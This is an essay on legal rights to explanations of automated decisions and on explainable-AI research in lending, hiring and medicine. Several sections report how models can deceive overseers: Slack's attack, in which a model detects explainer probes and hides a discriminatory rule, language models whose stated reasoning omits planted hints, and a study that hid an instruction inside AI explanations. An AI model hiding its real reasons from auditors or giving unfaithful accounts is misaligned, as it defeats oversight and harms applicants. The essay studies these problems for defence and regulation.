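Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job. Software ranks her near the bottom, and a manager reads the ranking and rejects her. Whether she gets an explanation depends on where she lives and how carefully the manager read her application.

| Law | Trigger | What she can learn | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No fixed time | Stricter conditions for sensitive data |
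| California, rules on automated decision-making technology | A significant decision in a listed area, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The system's purpose, its logic and how the business used the output | Notice before use; details on request | Trade secrets; an appeal can replace the right to opt out |
| Colorado, 2024 text | An adverse decision in a listed area, with AI as a substantial factor | The principal reasons, AI's contribution, and the data and their sources | With the adverse decision | Human review on appeal only if technically feasible |
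| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI in listed fields | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | Under the operator's own explanation plan | Only as far as technically feasible |

The UK's articles replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, they permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information about" a decision could mean the reasons for it or little more than the fact that software made it. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it. Article 22D lets ministers add to the safeguards and make regulations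 on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The regulator's advice to the public is partly out of date. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* notes that the new data protection provisions are in force, but still tells readers that in many circumstances they can "prevent automated processing". That describes the old law better than the new one, which mostly lets the organisation decide first and gives the person safeguards afterwards.

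California's privacy regulator completed its rules in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) summarises the rights as notice before use, access to meaningful information about the system's logic, inputs and outputs, a way to opt out, and an appeal to a human. The notice lets an applicant act before anyone rejects her, which none of the other three laws in the table does so directly.

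The final rules are much narrower than the first draft, from November 2023. Sourcepoint, a privacy software company, explains that they don't apply if a human reviews and analyses the output and is able to change it. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by assigning such a reviewer. If the warehouse manager studied the whole application, the woman would get nothing under these rules. The UK's trigger has the same effect, but Canada's Directive would still apply to a federal department that assigned such a reviewer.

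Colorado's legislature took the Canadian approach in 2024. The law it passed would require an employer to give the applicant reasons if AI was a substantial factor in her rejection, even if the manager made the final decision. She could also correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature then postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to give itself another session to change it. The 2024 text is useful as a design, but an employer should check the current statute before relying on it.

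South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and lists hiring and loan screening among its high-impact uses. The explanation duty is one of several standing measures it requires, including risk management and human supervision. Under the Act's general principles, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The operator judges whether its system is high-impact, though it can ask the science ministry to confirm.

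These laws mostly rely on lists of important areas, whereas Canada uses points. A list is harder for an organisation to manipulate than a points score, and an applicant can check it. But it treats everything in an area alike, and it misses harms that the legislature didn't foresee, which was Malgieri and Pasquale's complaint about the draft AI Act. The organisation also still decides whether its software counts as a substantial factor and whether its review counts as meaningful. New York's hiring law left employers to make a similar judgement, and few published an audit.

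### What the UK committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after a parliamentary inquiry, found that AI systems are often opaque and that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It described British law as "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people harmed by AI unable to get redress.

Part of the trouble is that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's report on one of the inquiry's hearings, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee also found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are less able to spot or prevent harm. A duty to explain that falls only on them has the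 same weakness.

The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, with risk-based rules for the rest, so it accepts that duties should rise with the stakes. But it also found that people don't know when AI is involved, which is a serious problem for the compromise. Someone who doesn't know that software assessed her has no reason to look for the web page that explains it.

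### When small decisions add up

A points system might well have put the refusal of CK's €10-a-month phone contract at the lowest level. She would then have got a general description, and the courts might never have had to decide what an individual explanation must contain. Small sums also matter more to people with little money. The 2024 Canadian draft partly allows for this by making the characteristics of the people affected one of the factors that determine the level.

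Small errors can also do more total harm than large ones. For example, one system might make two million minor decisions a year and another a thousand serious ones, with both systems wrong 1% of the time. If a minor error costs someone £30 and a serious one £10,000, the minor errors cost £600,000 a year in total and the serious ones £100,000. A law based on the stakes of each decision would still set stricter requirements for the second system.

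The first system still need not send two million letters, since few people would contest a £30 mistake and testing a few thousand of its decisions would find the errors more cheaply. The number of decisions is a reason to require better documentation and testing, and the stakes of each one are a reason to require an individual explanation, so using a single scale for both duties is a mistake. The Canadian tool partly separates them, because it suggests that departments review an assessment more often when a system handles many cases or affects many people.

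A duty that depends on the stakes is harder to apply when many small decisions affect the same person. An app might offer a courier slightly worse jobs than other couriers all month. No single offer is significant, but together they may reduce her income for the month by a quarter. The UK committee heard of AI flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and an employer could argue that a flag isn't yet a decision. A law could treat related outputs as one decision once their combined effect is significant. California partly addresses the problem by covering decisions about pay.

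### "Where technically feasible"

South Korea's duty to explain applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible. If feasibility is judged by the model the company chose, the duty is weakest for the most opaque models, and a company can reduce its obligations by choosing one. If it is judged by the task, a company that could have used a readable model with similar accuracy can't use its model's opacity as an excuse. The second reading keeps the duty meaningful, but it requires a regulator willing to question a company's choice of model.

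Even under the first reading of the phrase, a developer can nearly always describe its training data and the main criteria it meant the system to use. A company that can rerun its model can also search for a counterfactual, however complex the model is. But the phrase puts at risk an accurate account of why the model reached a particular result, which is what a rejected applicant most needs.

Colorado's 2024 text applies the same words to human review of appeals. They should rarely excuse a company from providing that review, because a person can almost always read a file. A company that refuses would usually be objecting to the expense, and a legislature that wants to accept expense as an excuse should say so.

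Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, counts opacity as part of the risk score. It asks whether the algorithm can explain how it arrives at its outputs, so an opaque system can end up with more duties. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU's Court of Justice also refused to accept complexity as an excuse. Both give companies a reason to choose models they can explain, unlike the Korean wording, which on its weaker reading rewards them for choosing opaque ones.

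Supporters of the four views disagree about whether explanations accurately describe what a model did and whether they help overseers catch its mistakes. They also disagree about whether explanations stay useful when organisations must produce millions of them, and whether the benefits of each duty justify the expense.

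## Whether explanations describe the model accurately

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with a given input, and all four views depend on it to some extent. If a bank's letters give income as the reason when its model relied mostly on postcodes, the bank repeats the mistake in every letter, 50,000 times a year in the loan example. Documentation can have the same problem, because providers use post-hoc methods to describe a model's general patterns in the technical file. A false counterfactual can prompt a pointless appeal or discourage a justified one. If the law requires individual explanations only for serious decisions, any false explanations will be about serious decisions.

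Faithfulness also matters legally in the EU, because a letter that sounds plausible but cites the wrong factors doesn't meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. Even a faithful letter can go out of date, because it describes one version of the model.

### What a reader can rule out

If a bank explained a refusal by writing "the model gave you 580", the explanation would be faithful but useless. Günther and colleagues therefore also test whether an explanation adds anything to the result. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model could treat other people.

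The definition starts from $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. Some of these, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, give the applicant the score she received. A smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, gives her that score and also fits the explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other people and list every pattern of results that each set of models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if the second list is sometimes shorter than the first:

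$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

Suppose a bank decides applications with a model that uses only income. The bank refuses a woman who earns £28,000 and writes to her that it would have approved her at £33,000. Three other applicants earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000.

| What the reader knows about the model | Possible patterns before the letter | Possible patterns after it |
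|---|---|---|
| It has one cutoff and approves everyone at or above it | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the refusal shows that the cutoff is above £28,000, so the lowest earner must fail. The model could approve both of the others, only the highest earner, or nobody. The letter puts the cutoff at £33,000 or lower, which rules out "nobody". In the second row, each of the three could get either result, and the letter doesn't narrow the possibilities because it gives the outcome only at exactly £33,000.

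Limiting how fast the score can change with income lets an applicant draw conclusions about incomes near the one the bank reports. A smoothness requirement isn't enough for this, because a smooth curve can still rise and fall within a few pence. Suppose the score can never move by more than 10 points per £1,000, and the bank reports that an income of £34,000 would have scored 610. If the pass mark is 600, the applicant can conclude that any income from £33,000 to £35,000 would pass if her debts stayed the same.

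Gradient explanations fail for a similar reason. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes slightly, for instance 4 points per £1,000 of income. Any model that gives the applicant 580 can be bent within a few pence of her income so that the slope there is 4 points per £1,000, without changing her score or anyone else's. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out none of the patterns that were possible before. Even a model that is almost a straight line can have tiny wiggles that make the slope at one point meaningless. A gradient is informative only if the slope can't change too quickly, because then the slope at her income also holds nearby.

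SHAP uses more of the model than a gradient does. The widely used version pairs the applicant's income with other people's debts, and her debt with other people's incomes. Her shares therefore depend on the overall average score and on the scores of people, real or imaginary, who have exactly her income or exactly her debt. A decision tree of unlimited depth can draw a box around each of the other applicants, small enough to contain nobody with exactly her income or debt, and assign any score inside it. If the tree adjusts scores elsewhere to keep the average the same, her shares remain −40 and −30 whatever scores the other applicants receive.

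Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree with $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ boxes, so a tree with three levels has at most eight. Once matching other people's scores uses up every box, none is left to adjust to produce the intended SHAP shares for the applicant.

### How much the proof takes away

The £33,000 letter is still true. If the applicant reapplies with exactly that income, nothing else has changed and the bank still uses the same model, she will get the loan. The definition doesn't count this in the letter's favour because a random sample will almost never include a person with exactly those details. However, she can't generalise from the letter. If her payslips prove an income of £34,000, she would naturally assume that the model would approve her, but an unrestricted model might not. The bank can check by running the model again at £34,000.

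Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is informative, however complex the model, if the bank guarantees that it is the *nearest* change that works. Everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual must then get the same result as her. The usual search software does not guarantee this. But when only income changes, the bank could test every whole-pound income from £28,001 to £32,999, which takes 4,999 runs. The applicant would then know that no smaller rise was enough. To promise her that £35,000 would also be enough, the bank would have to test that figure too, or build a model whose score never falls as income rises.

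Real models also differ from the ones in the proof. The negative results assume that inputs vary continuously, so that two people practically never share an exact value, but thousands of real applicants have the same type of bank account. Every real tree also has a finite depth, which makes SHAP informative in principle. It may still tell a reader little, since a tree with 30 levels can have more than a billion boxes and the theorem doesn't measure how much a reader learns. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

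The negative results also concern only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A loan officer who knows that the bank's models rarely behave wildly can still draw reasonable conclusions from an attribution. A regulator has less reason to be satisfied with probable conclusions, and collecting more explanations won't make them certain, because most of the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

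### Different reasons for the same decision

Different methods often produce different explanations of the same model's decision, a finding that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, confirms it for credit. It reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP don't always agree on whether an input helped or hurt, though they gave similar patterns for several inputs in a set of German loan data.

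*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME rank the inputs to a credit-risk model across a whole dataset. Eight of the top ten inputs were the same under both methods, but the input that LIME ranked first, owning a home, was eleventh under SHAP. A bank that reports only the main factor could give different accounts of the same model depending on which method it used.

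The top of an explanation's ranking of inputs is sometimes stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of a developer grouping numbers into bands, such as three bands of income. In the most affected case it cites, the grouping typically shifted between inputs about 5% of the total credit and blame that SHAP assigns. That was enough to reorder the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed.

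The same method can also give different explanations for the same decision. SHAP needs values for the inputs it treats as unknown, and software usually takes them from a random sample of other people's records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each with a different sample of 100 records. With one type of neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top factor differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A more careful way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, the usual top factor ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

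In these tests, the SHAP shares barely changed in size, but several were so close that a slight shift changed their order. A bank that reported "income and debt mattered about equally" would therefore describe the model more accurately than one that named whichever input ranked higher in a single run. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. They also warn against the popular shortcut of replacing the sample with a few typical records, which gives steadier results that often differ from those SHAP produces with the full data. Banks that use tree models can avoid some of this variation because a special version of SHAP calculates the shares for trees exactly.

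### Explanations that hide the reason

LIME and SHAP probe a model with invented applicants, many of whom don't resemble any real one. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider can exploit this. The provider adds a detector that distinguishes real applicants from invented ones. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to the real applicants and a harmless rule to the invented ones, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

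In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the attack using data about American defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP exposed the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone.

A result from Günther and colleagues helps explain why the attack works. Even if income and debt always rise together, SHAP runs the model on high earners with no debts, who don't exist. Changing the model's outputs for these imaginary people can change the SHAP shares without changing any real decision. This is true even of quite simple models, so limiting complexity doesn't solve the problem when inputs are that closely tied.

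Researchers have had some success in catching such manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats Slack's attack and applies a new test, AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Detection is harder to guarantee when nobody knows what to look for. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that manipulation remains possible even when outsiders can see every prediction, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. This is a strong argument for giving regulators the model as well as its file.

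A provider can choose whichever true counterfactual suits it, so it may not need to falsify anything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this risk.

### Matching the methods to the law

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanations from data protection law, product liability and company directors' duties. The requirements differed between fields, and existing methods did not fully meet those of any field. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how far a reader could trust the explanation. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber examined the gap between explanation methods and the EU's right to an explanation.

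In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars examined current explanation methods and found them hard to understand and poorly suited to helping people use their GDPR rights, though some were optimistic about the methods' prospects.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reach a more encouraging result, at least for SHAP. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity, and weighted these by what they think each article of the AI Act demands. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, SHAP got full marks for faithfulness, 4 out of 5 for robustness and 3 out of 5 for brevity:

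$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6}{3} = 0.80$$

Anchors, which searches for simple rules, came second with 0.68. ChatGPT estimated the initial ratings, and the three researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. The researchers describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

The ranking depends heavily on SHAP's stability rating of 4, which looks too high for the sampled version given Hwang's reruns. If SHAP got a 1, as Anchors did for its random search, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues tested whether different legal weights would change their ranking and found that they didn't, but they don't report a similar test for the ratings. They also note that SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply to exact values and that approximations can do worse. A bank that cited this paper to defend its letters would have to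 show that it computes SHAP exactly, or at least that its approximations are stable.

Measuring faithfulness directly would be better than rating it from the literature, but researchers have several measures that can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about this problem.

### Models that state their own reasons

When a company has a language model read a job application, recommend a rejection and write out its reasons, those reasons may not match what led to the recommendation. They read like a manager's note, but the model produces them the same way it produces any other text.

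Researchers test whether a model's explanations are accurate by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

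Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The test also used hints that a model could follow without writing out any steps. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR found that models nearly always disclosed using a hint when it was complicated enough to need written steps. This suggests that stated reasoning is most reliable on tasks that are hard for the model, and rejecting a job applicant isn't one of them. Research from late 2026 suggests that stated reasoning is becoming less reliable even on hard tasks, because newer models solve more of them without visible reasoning.

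An employer can run the same kind of test on its own system by changing only the name on an application and running the model many times on both versions. If the rejection rate changes and the stated reasons never mention the name, the reasons are not faithful. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model from a large provider can run it too.

Banks may also use a language model only to turn SHAP values into a readable letter. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that this can produce persuasive but unfaithful accounts. The risk is easier to control in this case, because a checker can compare the letter with the numbers it summarises. But if the SHAP values were misleading, a fluent letter would make them more convincing.

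### After the model changes

Suppose the refused applicant finds a better job, reaches £33,000 by the autumn and applies again. The bank has a new model by then and refuses her. Her letter described the old model accurately, but she planned around it for months and didn't know the bank had since replaced that model.

A new model can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings of the inputs differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because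 of age.

Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, but these disagreements show that validators can't assume old explanations still hold just because a new model makes the same decisions. Keeping the same type of model doesn't fully prevent explanations from changing. They also changed when Hwang and colleagues retrained models from different random starting points, usually more on small datasets.

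Putting the model's version and the date on each letter would cost almost nothing. A bank could go further and honour a counterfactual for, say, six months, as shops do with a written quote. Applicants could then plan around it, but this would sometimes bind the bank to a model it had withdrawn for being wrong.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes monitoring explanations continuously. Its central measure is the share of a system's decisions that nobody can explain well enough. Half of each explanation's quality score depends on how much of the prediction its main factors account for, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME agree, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. In the one case Pathak studied, a fraud detection system handling 50,000 transactions a day, the model was 98.46% accurate, but the explanations for 23% of its decisions fell below the required quality on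 the day of the audit. Among the riskiest transactions, the figure was 62%.

Breaking the results down by risk is a good idea, but the case is weak evidence for the measure. Pathak reports that the share of poorly explained decisions rose steadily by 0.008 a week and reached the limit of 0.25 in week 52. At that rate, the share would have started below zero, which is impossible. The score also rewards consistency more than faithfulness. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong, and a correct explanation should change after an update, but that change would count against it.

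The bank can check counterfactuals more simply. After each update, it can run the new model on the changed details suggested in its recent letters and count how many of those people the model would still approve. If the model would now refuse some of them, the bank can write to those people.

### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in serious cases and use readable ones instead. An organisation then needs no second method to approximate the model, and a reader can check the calculation. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* revives the argument for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, meaning tables of facts such as income and debt. It presents readable models as necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful right to contest a decision.

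One common kind of readable model adds up a separate curve for each input. The bank can publish the curves, and anyone can look up the points for their income and debts. In the loan example, low income alone cost the applicant 30 points, high debt alone cost 20, and having both cost another 20. A model that kept the two separate effects but couldn't represent the combination would give her

$$650 - 30 - 20 = 600$$

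and approve the loan. If people with both problems really do default more often, this is a mistake, and it is the kind of accuracy that a readable model may give up. Developers can reduce the loss by adding a few curves for pairs of inputs, which people can still read as charts. Rich Caruana's pneumonia study in 2015 used a model of this kind, and it predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, a much less readable combination of many decision trees.

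The best recent comparison suggests that readable models are usually only slightly less accurate on tabular data. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven readable models of this additive type against seven standard machine learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. That result is an average over public datasets, so a particular bank could still lose some accuracy. If a readable model were half a percentage point less accurate, a bank with 200,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes annually.

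The comparison may also be becoming outdated. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It clearly outperformed the best earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 records, but nobody can read it as they would a scorecard. If models like it keep improving, choosing a readable model could mean giving up more performance.

Readable models also need constraints. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up one curve per input, if those curves can jump about without limit. A bank gets the full benefit of a readable model only when it publishes the curves themselves and keeps them smooth enough to follow.

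For loan scoring, the evidence supports requiring a bank to show that its opaque model outperforms a good readable one on the bank's own data before it relies on post-hoc explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want something similar from developers. An employer whose software reads free-text applications has no comparably capable readable model to switch to. It could ask applicants for structured answers and score those with a readable model, but it would then ignore anything the form leaves out.

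## Whether explanations improve human oversight

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. A loan officer reviewing a refused application might see a score of 580, with SHAP values of −40 for income and −30 for debt, and then have to decide whether to let the refusal stand. Laws that rely on human oversight tend to be based on the assumption that such explanations help.

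### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

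The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what helps people read an output, so it doesn't clearly require reasons to be shown with every score. The Omnibus also postponed this part of the Act to December 2027. Oversight is supposed to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, documentation and accuracy among those requirements. The overseer is therefore a last safeguard and matters mostly when the system is wrong.

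Explanations improve oversight if they help people overrule a system's wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones, and researchers can test whether they do. Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Suppose each decision has two possible outcomes and the system is right in a share $a$ of cases. If the overseer follows right outputs at rate $f$ and overrules wrong ones at rate $o$, the share of correct final decisions is

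$$A = af + (1-a)o$$

Now suppose an explanation makes the overseer agree with the system more often, by the same amount $\delta$ whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy changes by

$$a\delta-(1-a)\delta=(2a-1)\delta$$

If the system is right 75% of the time, an overseer who agrees with it 10 percentage points more often becomes 5 points more accurate but catches fewer mistakes. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better oversight unless the researchers also report $f$ and $o$.

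### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, people judge a series of cases for which the researchers know the right answers. One group works alone, a second sees the AI's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the explanation added. Comparing the third group only with the first would not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

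Tests of whether explanations improve oversight also need to include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have looked helpful.

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The interventions tested, such as explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies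 used novices, which limits how far the results apply to loan officers or doctors.

### The record up to 2023

The largest summary of these experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Performance did not differ significantly whether or not people saw an explanation. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found no measurable benefit from adding explanations to predictions.

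The results varied so much between experiments that the average could have hidden a real benefit from explanations in some settings. The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more than explanations did. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

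Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research project. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews, where adding a person made the AI's results less accurate. A legislature may still want human oversight for other reasons, such as accountability, but it should not expect explanations alone to make someone who judges the cases poorly judge them well.

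*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw some predictions from a normal model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations, which were heat maps over the chest X-rays.

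| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the university's account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density. That should have been a warning, but with the heat maps the clinicians recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy. This could have been chance, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless, but it suggests they were unlikely to offset the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased model caused.

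Explanations may also add little when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

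### More agreement, or better judgement?

Newer experiments use language models, whose explanations can be fluent sentences instead of heat maps. These experiments also separate the effects of explanations more carefully.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve up to 16 visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction, then fell slightly to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

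The explanation made people surer of their answers without improving them. This is bad for oversight, because an overseer who feels sure has less reason to look at a file again. However, the sample is small, and people who have just reconsidered an answer may be reluctant to do so again.

Language models can write persuasively, and their wording might be to blame. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

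The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their style. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Extremely persuasive language did not increase agreement further, perhaps because it put people off. Requiring sober language would therefore not solve the main problem, because neutral explanations were enough to make people agree more.

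*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations among the recent tests of ordinary judgement. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car from its photographs and specifications. Three car experts set the right answers, and the researchers picked the cars so that the AI's advice was right for 75% of them.

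Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in the simpler display and by 3.8 points in the more detailed one. The combined effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, but only borderline in a two-sided test.

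| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Using the earlier formula, the gain is

$$0.75\times4.7-0.25\times2.3\approx2.9\text{ points}$$

The improvement in participants' scores came entirely from following good advice more often. They caught slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, although that drop could be due to chance. Participants with the fullest display and explanations scored 66.9%, whereas accepting every piece of advice without reading anything would have scored 75%.

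This gain depends on the model being accurate. If explanations had the same effects for a group of applicants about whom the model was right only a quarter of the time, they would lower accuracy by about half a point. A discriminatory model often does well overall but badly on one group, and this is the kind of failure lawmakers most want an overseer to catch.

Mishra and colleagues also found that more detail can make mistakes harder to catch. When the display showed that the photographs and the specifications had led the AI to the same conclusion, people overruled only 25.0% of its wrong advice, down from 37.5%. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation. But the same model had produced both assessments, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

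Even a fully readable model may not help an overseer catch errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see how a simple model priced flats were less able to notice its large mistakes than people who could not. The readable models that Cynthia Rudin recommends have other advantages, since a validator can study one without time pressure and an applicant can check the calculation. But an officer with many files to review may examine the model's arithmetic instead of the applicant's circumstances.

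### Whether anyone reads them

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare formats of explanation and found that people often hardly looked at them. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people.

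In some of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants given these explanations, 87% did not follow it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before making their final choice.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test. It came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. Some people may also have read it and sensibly declined to give an answer they knew was wrong. The reading times are more informative. People spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice as when it didn't.

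Skipping the explanation when a decision looks right saves time, but it can hide biases that the reviewer and the model share. Suppose a loan officer and a scoring model are both biased against people who have changed jobs often. The officer will agree with the low score at a glance and never read the explanation that would have revealed the bias. The officer is then most likely to read explanations when they already disagree with the score, which is when oversight needs the least help.

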